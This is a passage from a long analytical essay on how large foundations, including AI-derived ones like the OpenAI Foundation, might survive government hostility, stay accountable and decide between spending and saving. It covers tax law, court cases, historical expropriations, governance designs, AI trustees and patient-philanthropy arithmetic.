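Officials have also considered a much faster method. Section 501(p) of the tax code suspends an organisation's exemption as soon as the government designates it as a supporter of terrorism. The organisation cannot contest the suspension in a tax case, so it would have to challenge the designation itself. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump weighs executive order targeting nonprofits over alleged terrorist ties* relayed a Wall Street Journal report of 6 November that officials had spent months on such an order. No president has used the provision in this way, and the people who described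 the order said that Trump might never sign it. The White House told Lee (2026) that talk of the order was "baseless speculation" (*Draconian Trump Executive Order Could Strip Art Orgs of Nonprofit Status*).

Losing tax exemption would hurt some foundations much more than others. A charity that lives on deductible gifts could lose most of its income, whereas an old foundation with no living donor would mainly owe tax on its returns. If a $20 billion endowment earned 7.5% and paid the 21% corporate rate on all of those earnings, the bill would be $315 million a year, almost a third of what it could give away at a 5% payout. The OpenAI Foundation has more to lose because it holds unsold shares that have risen enormously. If those shares cost it almost nothing, selling its end-2025 holdings without an exemption could bring a federal tax bill of about $35 billion. Diversifying soon, while it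 is still exempt, would therefore protect it from that tax as well as from a fall in OpenAI's share price.

### What the courts have done

Joshua Mintz, the MacArthur Foundation's general counsel, writes in a personal capacity in *Inside Job* (2026) that federal trial courts have been the main protection for foundations and nonprofits so far. He cites more than 400 trial-court successes in 2025 by one legal group, Democracy Forward. In one of that year's best-known cases, brought by Harvard, a judge ruled that the government had unlawfully cut more than $2 billion of the university's research funding. *Judges and Grand Juries Reject Trump's Efforts to Investigate* (Schulkin, Goodman and Khan, 2026) documents many cases in which courts and grand juries rejected the administration's subpoenas, search warrants and indictments.

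But Mintz adds that appeal courts and the Supreme Court have paused or reversed some of the victories. Winning can also take too long. Olson quotes Samuel Handwerger, a forensic accountant at the University of Maryland, who expects the greatest harm to come from banks that drop controversial clients, followed by frightened donors and the cost of audits. He ranks losing the tax exemption "a distant fourth". A court can restore an exemption more easily than it can make a bank reopen an account.

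Open Society Foundations has already had to suspend work with some partners because of American sanctions connected to the International Criminal Court. Its *Why We're Suing to Defend the International Criminal Court* explains that the sanctions forbid Americans to "support" certain people, which can include giving training or legal advice. Open Society and three other groups sued the government in August 2026. Judges had blocked similar orders in 2021 and 2025, but those rulings protected only the people who had brought the cases. In October the government extended the sanctions to the court itself.

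### How foundations responded

Some foundations increased their spending. In May 2026 Open Society pledged $300 million over five years for democratic rights and economic security in the United States, according to *‘We will not be intimidated into silence’* (Beaty, 2026). MacArthur committed $100 million over two years to voting rights, civil rights and related work, and the McKnight Foundation in Minnesota approved an extra $20 million from its endowment for 2026. More than 100 foundations publicly united against the government's pressure. Lawson Bader, who runs the conservative DonorsTrust, defended the right of Open Society and Ford to work without harassment when there was no evidence of a crime.

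Other foundations became more careful. The Gates Foundation changed the terms of a scholarship programme for minority students, and a conservative group's complaint to the IRS about it then went no further. In August 2025 The New York Times reported that the foundation had also stopped working with Arabella Advisors, a consultancy that Republicans had attacked for its links to liberal donors. The foundation called this a business decision. Nobody knows how common such retreats are, because foundations seldom announce the grants they decide not to make and full data on grants take years to appear.

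Mintz's advice shows how a cautious board might reason. He tells foundations not to be "anticipatorily obedient", meaning they should follow the law as it stands, not as officials might wish it to be. But he also suggests that a foundation whose mission is unrelated to immigration may not want to risk that mission by funding protests against immigration policy. This is sensible advice for each foundation, but if most of them follow it, groups that help immigrants will depend on the few funders who specialise in immigration, and those funders will be easy to single out.

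Funding for this kind of work can also fall once people are less alarmed. Beaty cites an analysis by Candid, a group that tracks grants, which found that foundation support for democracy tripled between 2016 and 2020 and fell by a third the following year.

### The arithmetic of survival

If a foundation faces a constant yearly risk *h* that a government will close it, take its assets or permanently frighten it away from its purpose, its chance of lasting *T* years is exp(−*hT*).

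| Yearly risk | Chance of lasting 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 1% | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| 3% | 47% | 22% | 5% |

A donor who wants a foundation to have a 90% chance of lasting 50 years needs the yearly risk of seizure to stay near 0.2%, or one in 500. We can't tell from history whether American foundations are that safe. No American government has seized a major general-purpose foundation since the Rockefeller Foundation opened in 1913, but even at a yearly risk of 2.7%, there would have been about a 5% chance of no seizures in those 113 years. Counting thousands of foundations doesn't improve the estimate much, because they all operated under the same governments. Even several centuries of safety didn't protect England's monasteries, which Henry VIII dissolved between 1536 and 1540.

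The risk also changes with the government. For example, a country might have a 90% chance of staying friendly to foundations, with a risk of 0.1% a year, and a 10% chance of turning hostile, with a risk of 10% a year. A foundation there would have an 86% chance of lasting fifty years, but nearly all of that comes from the friendly case. If the government turned hostile, which is when a counterweight would matter most, the foundation's chance of lasting that long would be less than 1%.

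### Why more foundations may not help

If ten foundations each had a 1% chance a year of being ended, independently of the others, at least one would have a 99% chance of lasting a century. But a new law, a hostile president or a currency collapse can end them all at once. Suppose half of each foundation's risk comes from events that would end every foundation in the country, and the other half from events that would end only that one. The chance that at least one survives the century falls to 61%. Adding 990 more foundations leaves it at 61%, because the shared events alone have a 39% chance of ending them all in that time.

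A government can close foundations and take their assets quickly, as Turkey's did after a failed coup in July 2016. A single emergency decree closed 1,229 foundations and associations, along with more than 1,000 private schools and 15 universities. The government said they belonged to or had links with the religious movement it blamed for the coup. Their number did not protect them, because they were all accused of the same connection and subject to the same legal system. Thousands of other Turkish foundations stayed open, but they had seen what could happen to an institution the government considered an enemy.

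### Would AI make expropriation easier?

AI would make it easier for a hostile government to find something to punish a foundation for. A large foundation has thousands of grants, contracts and emails, and an investigator with enough time can usually find a mistake in them. The IRS lost about a quarter of its staff in the first months of 2025, which limits how many audits it can do. With capable AI agents, it could examine every foundation in the country every year, and a political appointee could choose which violations to pursue.

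Automation could also remove employees who might refuse improper orders. The ban on politically ordered audits works partly because IRS employees who receive such a request must report it to an inspector general. If software selected and ran the audits, a few officials could change its instructions without asking anyone else to break the law. A legislature could require tamper-proof logs and outside inspection, which might make political interference easier to prove than it is today, but a government that planned to misuse the software would have little reason to agree.

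On the other hand, a state made rich by automation would need a foundation's money less. Henry VIII wanted the monasteries' land partly because it could transform his finances. By contrast, the OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion would pay for less than nine days of American federal spending. But Henry's motives were not only financial, and the reported plans of 2026 would raise little revenue. Governments that act against foundations because of what they fund would still have that motive, however rich they became.

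AI would also help foundations defend themselves, by checking their grants for violations and making document requests cheaper to answer. That should be enough against a government that still has to persuade an independent judge, but better legal work achieves little when the government doesn't have to. AI therefore seems likely to raise the yearly risk a lot in countries with weak courts and much less where courts remain strong, although nobody has the data to estimate either increase.

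### Several jurisdictions

Spreading an endowment across countries directly reduces shared risk. In the earlier example, a shared event has a 39% chance of ending every foundation in a country within a century. With foundations in two unconnected countries, there would be an 85% chance that those in at least one country survived. With three countries, the chance would be 94%.

The Carl Zeiss Foundation, which owned the optical company Zeiss in Jena, Germany, survived partly because of such a split. Its wealth was in factories, so the hyperinflation did not wipe it out. At the end of the Second World War, American troops took more than a hundred managers and scientists from its companies to western Germany before handing Jena to the Soviet army. The authorities in the east expropriated the Jena factories in 1948, and the foundation carried on in the west.

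Open Society also moved its Budapest operations to Berlin in 2018, under pressure from the Hungarian government. Central European University, which Soros had founded, moved most of its teaching to Vienna. In 2020 the European Union's highest court ruled that the law that had forced the university out was illegal, but by then it had left. Both institutions survived, but Hungary lost much of what they had done there, which shows that a foreign endowment can keep an institution alive even when it can no longer help people as much in the country it left.

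Spreading offices across countries is also not enough if the assets stay in one. A Swiss foundation that owns shares in American AI companies still relies on American law to protect them. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, so even a state could not protect money it kept in other countries' financial systems. After an AI transition, the most valuable companies might all be in one or two countries, and a foundation would then have to accept lower returns to hold much of its wealth elsewhere.

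Foreign links can attract suspicion. The September 2025 memorandum orders investigations of organisations with close ties to foreign foundations or "influence networks" if they break the law on foreign agents or launder money to support domestic terrorism. An American donor might do better to set up a separate foundation abroad from the start, with its own trustees and investments, than to move money out once trouble begins.

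Having separate state and federal governments can also help an endowment survive. Congress repeatedly failed to grant the Rockefeller Foundation a federal charter, so New York State chartered it in 1913. The president cannot simply dissolve a foundation with a state charter, although the federal government can still tax or prosecute it.

### Small endowments and public support

A donor with $20 billion could create fifty foundations of $400 million each. All would be below the $500 million threshold in a January 2025 executive order that told federal agencies to identify large foundations they might investigate. Small institutions also escape many targeted taxes. The new university tax, for example, exempts colleges with fewer than 3,000 tuition-paying students. Fifty boards are also unlikely to all give in to the same threat at once.

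Small size did not protect the English monasteries. Parliament closed the poorest first, partly because they had fewer powerful friends. A $400 million foundation with a 5% payout can spend $20 million a year, and one serious federal investigation could use up a large part of that. Small endowments would be safer if they paid into a shared legal defence fund, which would be harder for the government to exhaust.

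Public support can matter more than legal design, but only when the government has to listen. In autumn 1536, tens of thousands of people in northern England rebelled, partly to save the monasteries. Henry VIII promised concessions, waited until the rebels had gone home, and executed their leaders the next year. American foundations and the organisations they supported could lobby elected senators, and the Senate rejected the 40-year limit in 1969 and the 10% tax in 2025.

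A foundation that funds hospitals, scholarships and local newspapers gains supporters in every district, which is one reason to keep funding them alongside more contentious work. But a board that depends on that goodwill may avoid any grant that could lose it. Allies across party lines also give a foundation political support, and may restrict it less. Bader, who does not share the politics of Open Society and Ford, defended them because a later government could use the same powers against conservative donors.

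## Who would hold a permanent foundation to account?

A foundation that holds its money in several countries, picks its own board and depends on no customers or members is hard for a hostile government to silence. The same arrangements make it hard for the public to stop the foundation if it does harm. A large fund of this kind is itself a concentration of private power, which a counterweight is supposed to check.

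That power could grow. If a foundation earns 10% a year on its endowment after full automation and spends 3%, the endowment grows by 7% a year. If the economy grows by 5% a year, the endowment becomes between six and seven times as large relative to the economy after a century.

### The dead-hand objection

Critics have long complained that permanent endowments let the dead govern the living. In *Foundation* (1757), an article for the French *Encyclopédie*, the economist Turgot argued that founders cannot pass on their zeal, so the people who run a charity eventually stop caring about its purpose. Needs also change, yet Europe was still full of leper hospitals long after leprosy had become rare. He concluded that nobody has the right to bind people not yet born, and that governments may redirect or abolish old foundations. He preferred voluntary subscriptions, because donors would stop paying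 if someone misused the money.

In an 1833 essay on corporation and church property, the philosopher John Stuart Mill agreed that the state may put old endowments to new uses, though he wanted it to respect the claims of living people who depended on them. He also thought donors' experiments deserved a fair trial. In April 1869, The Spectator described him as insisting that an educational experiment be given enough time before anyone interfered.

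Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune from the retailer Sears, Roebuck, attacked endowments as "perpetuities" in two magazine articles in 1929 (Philanthropy Roundtable, *Julius Rosenwald’s Crusade*). "Real endowments are not money, but ideas," he said (My Jewish Learning, *Julius Rosenwald*). He believed that donors should work on their own generation's problems and leave later ones to later donors (Philanthropy Roundtable, *Julius Rosenwald’s Timeless Legacy of Donor Intent*).

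Rosenwald applied this to his own foundation. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Rosenwald Fund a Precursor of the Gates Foundation*, he told the foundation to spend all its money within 25 years of his death, brought people from outside his family onto the board and limited the terms of every trustee except himself. He died in 1932, and the fund closed in 1948.

Turgot complains both that foundations change too much, by losing their founders' zeal, and that they change too little, by continuing to pay for leper hospitals. Closing a foundation solves both problems. Letting the state redirect dead donors' money solves only the second, and also lets the state raid institutions that are still active. *Perpetual Foundations* (2020), a blog post about Mill's essay, points out that Mill's real opponents were living clergymen who depended on church endowments, and raises the question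 of whether politicians should be able to take Harvard's endowment.

### Rob Reich's defence of foundations

A foundation that makes bad decisions has no customers to lose, as a company does, and no election to lose, as a politician does. Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher who has written about what might justify foundations in a democracy, writes in *Philanthropy in the Service of Democracy* (Stanford Social Innovation Review) that "there's no way to unelect Bill and Melinda Gates." Grantees could tell a foundation about its mistakes, but they usually want another grant, which gives them a reason not to criticize it.

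Taxpayers also help pay for private giving, and they pay a larger share when the donor is rich. In Reich's example, which uses 2017 tax rates, a $1,000 gift costs a donor in the top bracket $610 and a donor on an ordinary income $850. The government covers the rest through the tax deduction. Most Americans get no deduction because they don't itemise their tax returns.

Reich considers two main defences, one of which he calls the pluralism argument. Elected governments tend to fund what the typical voter wants, so foundations can support things that only a minority values. In a 2013 essay quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Rob Reich on philanthropy and what foundations are good for* (2013), he wrote that this can "diminish government orthodoxy". But he finds the argument fairly weak, because the resulting variety reflects the tastes of the rich. Ordinary people could also produce variety through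 small gifts.

Reich has more confidence in the discovery argument. Officials need results before the next election and companies need profits, but a foundation can pay for a social experiment that might take decades and might fail. Its freedom from voters and customers is usually a fault, but it is useful here. If the experiment works, the foundation should hand it over to the government or the market, a process Reich compares to an audition. Andrew Carnegie helped build more than 1,500 public libraries on condition that towns contributed money each year, and the towns later took full responsibility for them.

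Foundations may also serve justice between generations, which Reich discusses with the political theorist Chiara Cordelli in his book *Just Giving* (2018). People not yet born cannot vote, and today's voters have little reason to pay to address problems decades away. A foundation can start work on those problems early.

The discovery argument would justify only some of what a counterweight does, such as developing a reading programme that a government might adopt if it succeeds. A government will not take over lawsuits against itself, so work of that kind relies mainly on the pluralism argument. In Boston Review's *Policy Advocates*, Paul Brest, a former president of the Hewlett Foundation, counts advocacy for policy change as part of pluralism.

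If full automation took away small donors' wages, they could no longer supply much variety in giving, so pluralism would depend more on foundations. But if wealth also became more concentrated, the foundations would represent the tastes of even fewer people.

Reich does not claim that existing foundations live up to his standard. Edwin Embree, who ran Rosenwald's fund, complained in 1949 of "an ominous absence of that social pioneering" he thought foundations existed to do. The historian Benjamin Soskis objected that Reich's theory offered no way to judge particular gifts, such as the Koch brothers' support for free-market research. In *Rob Reich Responds*, Reich accepted this and said such judgements would need closer historical and social research.

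### Replies to Reich

The economist Christopher Coyne defends foundations as an exercise of donors' liberty. In *The Rights of the Wealthy*, his contribution to the Boston Review forum on Reich's essay, he compares creating a foundation to buying a car. He argues that other people may think it wasteful but should tolerate it unless it violates their rights. He also doubts that governments are much more accountable than foundations, because few voters know how their representatives vote on cancer research or the arts, and each voter has to choose between bundles of policies.

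Reich answered in Boston Review's *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy* that if foundations are just another form of consumption, Coyne should call for an end to their tax breaks. That doesn't address donors who ask for no tax break. Their liberty is a good reason to let them spend as they like while they are alive, but a weaker reason to enforce their instructions for centuries. People who value donors' liberty can still dislike perpetual foundations. A study from the Capital Research Center (1998) recommends that foundations close within 25 years of their donors' deaths, but opposes any law that would force them to.

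Larry Kramer, then president of the Hewlett Foundation, told the forum that he felt accountable to public opinion. Reich thinks this makes matters worse, since a foundation that worries about its reputation will avoid unpopular lawsuits as well as experiments that might fail. He considers this a reason to prefer foundations with closing dates.

Two other participants, Pablo Eisenberg and Stanley Katz, proposed limiting a foundation's assets to $5 billion or $15 billion. Reich saw no urgent need, because foundations were small compared with governments and companies. The Gates Foundation was giving about $3 billion a year at the time, while American governments spent more than $600 billion on schools. At the end of 2025, the OpenAI Foundation's holdings were about eleven times the $15 billion limit. At a 5% payout, its giving would still be small next to school spending, but it could easily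 dominate a field as small as research on digital minds.

In *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery*, the political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings challenged the idea that rich people should provide the pluralism. She asked whether the "government orthodoxy" that foundations are supposed to correct neglects the views of the rich. She suggested taxing philanthropists more and distributing the proceeds in grants of $10 million or $50 million, with juries or lotteries choosing among proposals from the public. Reich replied that this would resemble existing public science and arts agencies, which politicians can punish. The Senate had recently voted to cut off nearly all the National Science Foundation's money for political science. His reply is convincing for work that offends the government, but it doesn't show that billionaires have to choose the projects.

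Eric Beerbohm, another political theorist, asks in *Perpetual Giving Machines* whether discovery needs perpetual foundations. A foundation may need to outlast an election cycle, or even its founder, without needing to last forever. He also worries that if a foundation reliably provides a public service for generations, citizens may stop providing it for themselves through their government.

Reich largely agrees about perpetuity. He suggests a limit of 100 years, which Rockefeller's advisers had proposed to Congress in 1911. This concession by the critics of perpetuity is important for the argument about AI, because a fund that opens in 2027 and closes in 2127 could support people through any transition likely to happen this century. The case for a reserve therefore requires only that the fund be long-lived.

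### How AI could preserve a founder's wishes

Value drift has so far been hard to prevent because trustees die, and their successors have their own ideas and may start to put the institution first. *In Defense of Perpetuity* (Buchanan, 2017) quotes a complaint that foundation directors care above all about "preserving the resources and reputations" of their foundations.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI could let an institution pursue the same goals for a very long time. They discuss institutions in general, but their method would suit a foundation. The foundation would start with an AI system that had learned the founder's wishes in far more detail than a charter can record. The system could then rule on cases the founder had never considered. The foundation would store identical copies of the system in several places and compare them to detect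 and repair damage.

A working trustee also has to learn about the world, and learning might change its values. For an important decision, the foundation could start several fresh copies of the original system, give each a different summary of the facts and follow the majority. Other copies could do the daily work, with frequent resets and supervision by copies that had seen less of the world. If each fresh copy had an independent 1% chance of misjudging the founder's wishes, a majority of five would get them wrong about once in 100,000 decisions, but voting would not help if all five shared a flaw.

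The foundation could also test its AI systems in simulated situations and inspect their internal workings for signs of disloyalty. If some argument still led copies to doubt the founder's principles, a cautious institution could stop them from encountering it. Finnveden and colleagues note that even an incoherent set of values might survive this way, because nobody inside the institution would be allowed to think it through.

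They are confident that the information could be stored but less sure that AI systems would keep the same values. They think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate practically all the internal drift it wanted to avoid. This assumes AI that can do any task as well and as cheaply as a person, and reliable methods for making it pursue the intended goals. They claim stability over millions of years only for an institution with enough economic and military power to defend itself. A foundation would have no such power, and a state could still close it, but even two centuries of perfect obedience would be unprecedented.

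Founders might welcome this, but human disobedience has sometimes corrected their mistakes. Stephen Girard, a Philadelphia banker who died in 1831, left money for a boarding school for poor, white, fatherless boys. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled that the public board running the school could not exclude Black applicants. A Pennsylvania court then replaced the board with private trustees, who could keep following the will. The first Black pupils entered in 1968, after years of protests and another federal ruling.

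AI trustees faithful to Girard would have resisted for as long as the law allowed. They would also have left fewer people who could resign, speak to a reporter or quietly bend a rule. AI could therefore remove both the risk of value drift and the safeguard of human correction.

Later generations could ignore or outspend a single foundation with fixed values, so it would not amount to lock-in. The danger would be greater if many founders set up such foundations and their endowments grew faster than the economy. Turgot foresaw a version of this when he warned that if everyone who had ever lived had a tombstone, the living would have to clear the graves to grow food.

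An AI trustee does not have to defend a fixed purpose, however. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist every change except those from sources it endorses, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. A founder could tell an AI trustee to protect a fair procedure for revising the foundation's purpose and to accept the result. If the AI trustees themselves had interests, constantly resetting and testing them might be wrong, which would complicate their use by foundations that work on digital minds.

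With or without AI, a founder has to choose the procedure. A good procedure should resist both capture, where an outsider gains control of the foundation, and entrenchment, where nobody can correct the people or rules that control it.

### Fixed terms with outside renewal

A foundation could receive a 25-year charter and close when it expired unless an outside body renewed it. Its supporters would then have to show that it was still useful. If renewal were automatic, a passive reviewer would let the foundation continue after it had stopped being useful, as Turgot feared. Supporters could make their case with the reviews that Reich proposes, in which other experts or grantees assess a foundation's strategy and its likely effects on later generations.

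A fixed term, renewable after a review, protects strongly against entrenchment, even by an AI trustee, as long as people outside the foundation control its bank accounts when the term ends. It protects less well against capture. The BBC's royal charter usually lasts about ten years, and the government negotiates its renewal, which gives ministers leverage over the broadcaster. A foundation approaching renewal might likewise avoid suing whoever appointed the reviewers.

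Longer terms reduce this problem. Suppose a hostile government controls the reviewing body one time in five, independently at each review. The chance that it controls at least one review in 50 years is 67% with reviews every ten years and 36% with reviews every 25 years. However, with the longer term, a bad board may last for 25 years.

A founder could also name three reviewers, such as a court, a university and a randomly chosen citizens' panel, and let any two of them renew the charter. If each reviewer had an independent 20% chance of being under hostile control at each review, two or more would be hostile at about 10% of reviews. Over two reviews, the chance of a hostile majority at least once would be about 20%, compared with a 36% chance of hostile control under a single reviewer. A government that controlled all three reviewers through the same law would defeat the scheme. Sending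 a closed foundation's money to other charities instead of the treasury would also help, because officials would then gain no money by refusing renewal.

### Boards chosen by lot or by grantees

Random selection makes it hard for anyone to choose friendly trustees in advance. In 2024 the Austrian heiress Marlene Engelhorn let 50 randomly selected residents decide how to give away €25 million, and they divided it among 77 organisations. They had a single task that lasted a few months. Serving for three years would give trustees time to learn the work, but lobbyists would also be able to reach them in that time.

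New board members who depend on permanent staff for advice may approve whatever the staff suggest, and the same could happen with AI. If one AI system prepared every option and summary, the founder's original wishes could stay entrenched even though the board looked democratic. The members would need their own advisers, with access to the same records.

A randomly chosen board would also tend to share the majority's views, which is a problem when the majority supports the powerful actor. In January 1954, half of Americans told Gallup they had a favourable opinion of Senator McCarthy. A representative board might well have refused to create the Fund for the Republic.

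Grantees are more likely to support unpopular work, and they know a foundation's failings better than most people. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin argues in *The Power and Influence of Grantors* that a foundation's lack of accountability can spread to its grantees, as when a university defers to a donor on hiring or courses. Giving grantees seats would partly address this problem, but they could use their votes to direct money to themselves and keep newcomers out. A founder could limit this by giving them a minority of seats and barring their organisations from new grants during their terms.

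On a board of nine, existing trustees, grantees and a random draw could each fill three seats, so no group could act alone. If changing the foundation's purpose required seven votes, at least one member of each group would have to agree. That would make capture difficult, but a group that always voted together could also keep a bad purpose in place.

### Broad purposes and revision by courts

Under the doctrine of cy pres (Norman French for "as near as possible"), a court can change a charity's purpose when the original has become impossible or impractical. *Perpetual Foundations* gives the example of the City of London's Bridge House Estates, which was founded in 1282 to maintain bridges and still does, but now also funds other projects for London under this doctrine. A caretaker of a classical waqf had much less room to adapt.

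Courts often use the power cautiously. Beryl Buck died in 1975 and left oil shares worth about $10 million to help people in Marin County, a rich county near San Francisco. A takeover soon made the shares worth more than $250 million. The San Francisco Foundation, which managed the money, asked to spend some of it in poorer counties nearby, but a court refused in 1986 because the original purpose was still possible. AI fortunes could produce many such cases, since a gift for one narrow purpose may grow far beyond what that purpose needs.

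A founder can state a broad purpose, such as helping people whose interests governments neglect, so that the board can respond to new needs without asking a court or anyone else for permission. But almost any grant would fit such a purpose, so a court would have little basis for correcting the board. Broad wording keeps old instructions from binding the foundation, but it also entrenches the current trustees, especially when they choose their own successors.

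Letting a court revise a foundation's terms protects against capture only if the judges are independent. In the United States, usually only the state attorney general can sue over a charity's purpose, and an attorney general may ignore a failing foundation or pursue one for political reasons. A founder might therefore allow a wider group, including former grantees, to bring cases. This would make neglect less likely, but opponents could use the same right to keep the foundation permanently in court.

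### Dividing the money

A donor could avoid much of the problem by creating many smaller foundations instead of one large one. Under Eisenberg and Katz's lower cap of $5 billion, the OpenAI Foundation's end-2025 holdings would have to be split among 34 institutions. If one of them were captured or became entrenched, about 3% of the money would be affected. Shiffrin adds that independent foundations can check each other's claims, and can make a sound government policy more credible by testing it and finding no fault.

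The donor could also endow newspapers, legal groups and laboratories directly. They would then not depend on a foundation for their next grant and could criticise their original donor. They might become complacent, as Turgot expected of anyone with a guaranteed income, so an endowment might cover half of an organisation's budget and the organisation would raise the rest.

Dividing a foundation into separate institutions only helps if they are different from one another. If one donor chose 34 boards from the same circle of friends, the boards would probably make similar mistakes. Boards that all relied on copies of the same AI model would be even less independent, because one error in the model, or one instruction from the company that supplied it, could affect them all at once. The institutions would need separate trustees and, where AI had real authority, AI systems from different developers.

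Dividing an endowment among several foundations also makes fixed terms safer. A donor with $20 billion could create ten foundations of $2 billion, each with a 25-year term, and stagger the terms so that one comes up for renewal every two and a half years. A hostile government that stayed in office for eight years would oversee about three renewals. If it blocked all three, their money could pass to the other seven foundations.

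## When does keeping the money do more good than spending it sooner?

Each foundation's board has to decide how much of its endowment to spend every year. Money it keeps can grow, but early grants might prevent harm that later ones couldn't undo. Trammell has argued since 2020 that donors who care about the distant future usually spend too soon.

### Trammell's case for patience

Patient philanthropy means investing charitable money for a long time, perhaps centuries, and giving it away when it can do more good. Trammell explained the idea in a podcast interview, *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’…* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020). American shares have returned over 7% a year after inflation for the past century. At that rate money doubles about every ten years and grows roughly a thousandfold in a hundred.

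A high return alone doesn't justify waiting, because helping people costs more as they get richer. Trammell's central claim is that returns usually rise faster than this cost because most investors are impatient. Suppose an investment pays 6% a year, and making someone better off by a given amount costs 4% more each year. If investors think 6% is only just worth waiting for, the other two points must compensate them for wanting good things soon and caring less about their descendants than about themselves. A donor who cares equally about people whenever they live can do about 2% more good for each year of waiting, which compounds to about seven times as much after a century.

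Later donors should also know more. Nobody in 1820 could have given out bed nets to prevent malaria, because nobody knew that mosquitoes spread it. And some moments, such as the writing of a constitution that lasts for centuries, matter much more than others. Trammell thinks it would be a coincidence if the most important moments were happening now.

He calculates that if each doubling of spending adds the same amount of good and the present is a fairly typical time, patient donors should still spend a share of their money each year equal to the yearly risk of it losing its usefulness. That risk includes human extinction, value drift and expropriation. A 1% risk would mean a 1% payout rate.

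Real attempts have done less well than the calculations predict. Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790 for the cities to lend out and invest over 200 years. By 1990 Boston had about $5 million and Philadelphia about $2 million. Trammell blames low-return investments in Boston and early spending in Philadelphia. He thinks Franklin may still have done more good this way than by spending the money at once, though not astronomically more.

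The advantage of waiting can also be fragile. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* considers cash gifts to the poorest tenth of the world's people. The income at the top of that group has grown by 2.62% a year over the past 35 years, while global shares have returned about 5.2% a year over the past 125. If doubling someone's income always adds the same amount of well-being, an invested dollar does about 2.5% more good each year. But the charity evaluator GiveWell sometimes assumes that extra income loses value faster than that as people get richer. Under that assumption, the cost of doing the same amount of good grows by about 4.2% a year, which leaves a gain of only one percentage point a year, and a 1% yearly risk of losing the money would cancel it.

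How long to wait also depends on other donors. In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, Trammell (2021) models funders who support the same cause but differ in patience. In the simplest cases, the patient funder spends nothing at first and the impatient one spends nothing later. The impatient funder has an advantage because it can spend freely at the start, knowing that the other will pay for the cause later.

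In a reply under *Phil Trammell: The case for ignoring the world's current problems*, Trammell guessed that a perfectly patient donor who shared a narrow cause with one ordinary donor of equal wealth should start spending after about fifty years. A donor who wanted to raise everyone's living standards might have to wait a thousand years, though he admitted that such a fund probably wouldn't last that long.

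### Absolute size and share of wealth

Trammell and Patel apply similar reasoning to a fully automated economy and forecast that slow-spending foundations will receive a growing share of income. They doubt that America's 5% payout rule would do much to slow this growth, because returns will probably be many times higher than 5%. They expect the rule to be "close to meaningless" unless lawmakers raise the minimum.

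An endowment can grow enormously while its share of world wealth grows far less. In the 2020 interview, Wiblin and colleagues calculated that a fund earning 7% a year would grow about 750,000-fold in 200 years. But if its returns exceeded the growth of world wealth by two percentage points, its share of that wealth would grow only 52-fold.

For poverty relief, the absolute size of an endowment matters most, because a family needs a certain amount of food and housing however rich its neighbours are. A foundation that acts as a counterweight needs enough wealth relative to the organisations it opposes. If the foundation and a company it opposes both become ten times richer, the company can also hire ten times as many lawyers and buy ten times as much computing power. The cost of opposing a company therefore rises with the company's wealth, though some counterweight work, such as keeping an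 archive safe, has a fairly fixed cost.

A short calculation shows when a foundation's share would grow. Suppose everyone earns the same return, *r*. Other owners consume a fraction *c* of their wealth each year, so their wealth grows at *r* − *c*. The foundation pays out *p*, so its endowment grows at *r* − *p*. The ratio of the foundation's wealth to everyone else's therefore grows at

(*r* − *p*) − (*r* − *c*) = *c* − *p*.

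While the foundation is small, this is also very nearly the growth rate of its share of all wealth. The return cancels out, so the result is the same whether the return is 6% or 60%. If *c* is 8% and *p* is 5%, the share grows by 3% a year and doubles in about 23 years. If *c* is 2% instead, the share shrinks by 3% a year and halves in about the same time.

The formula leaves out wages, taxes, new donations and newly founded companies. It also assumes that grantees use up the money they receive. Wages would make things worse for the foundation, because other people could save from their earnings as well as their investments. A wealth tax could help it. If the government took 2% of private fortunes each year, exempted foundations and gave the money to people who spent it, the effect would be the same as raising *c* by two percentage points.

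The calculation supports Trammell and Patel's forecast about size, but their forecast about share depends on how much other owners consume. Higher returns help a foundation only if they make other owners spend a larger fraction of their wealth. That would happen if people saved a fixed proportion of their returns. Here is how a foundation with a 5% payout would do in that case:

| Return | Proportion of returns that other owners save | Fraction of wealth they consume (*c*) | Foundation's share of wealth |
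|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 1% | Halves in 17 years |
| 25% | 80% | 5% | Stays the same |
| 50% | 80% | 10% | Doubles in 14 years |
| 50% | 95% | 2.5% | Halves in 28 years |

Trammell and Patel's forecast is plausible if most owners behave as in the third row. But they also expect wealth to end up with the people who save almost everything, whom a counterweight would most need to match. An owner with $1 trillion who spent $1 billion a year on themselves would consume only 0.1% of their wealth annually. A foundation with a 5% payout would halve in size relative to that fortune every 14 years, even while it grew relative to the wealth of ordinary investors.

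One of Trammell and Patel's own proposals would change this by having governments require rich individuals to spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, as American foundations already must. If both faced the same 5% minimum, a foundation that paid out only the minimum could not fall behind a rich individual who earned the same return.

A foundation can also protect its share by spending less than 5%, if the law allows it. The OpenAI Foundation plans to pay out about 0.6%. At that rate, its share would double in about 50 years if other owners consumed 2%, but it would spend very little during that time.

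Equal returns may be the least realistic assumption, because so much charitable AI wealth is in one or two companies. A share that rises by 50% and then falls by 50% has an average return of zero, but it turns a dollar into 75 cents. Over many years, such swings reduce compound growth by about half the variance of the yearly returns. The reduction is about 18 percentage points a year for a single company's shares with a standard deviation of 60%, compared with little more than one point for a diversified portfolio with a standard deviation of 16%. A foundation that kept all its money in one such company would need a much higher average return to grow as fast as a diversified one.

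### A rule for waiting

To compare saving with spending, a board can multiply three numbers. *m* is how many times the money will grow, *q* is the chance that the foundation survives with its purpose intact, and *v* is how much good a later dollar does compared with a dollar today. Waiting does more good if

*m* × *q* × *v* > 1.

Suppose the money grows tenfold and has a 70% chance of surviving with its purpose intact. Each dollar saved is then worth seven later dollars on average, so waiting is better if a later dollar does more than a seventh as much good, or just over 14%. The threshold moves a lot with the other two numbers:

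| Growth | Chance of surviving with purpose intact | How much good a later dollar must do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 70% | 71% of a dollar today |
| 10 times | 70% | 14% |
| 10 times | 20% | 50% |
| 100 times | 70% | 1.4% |

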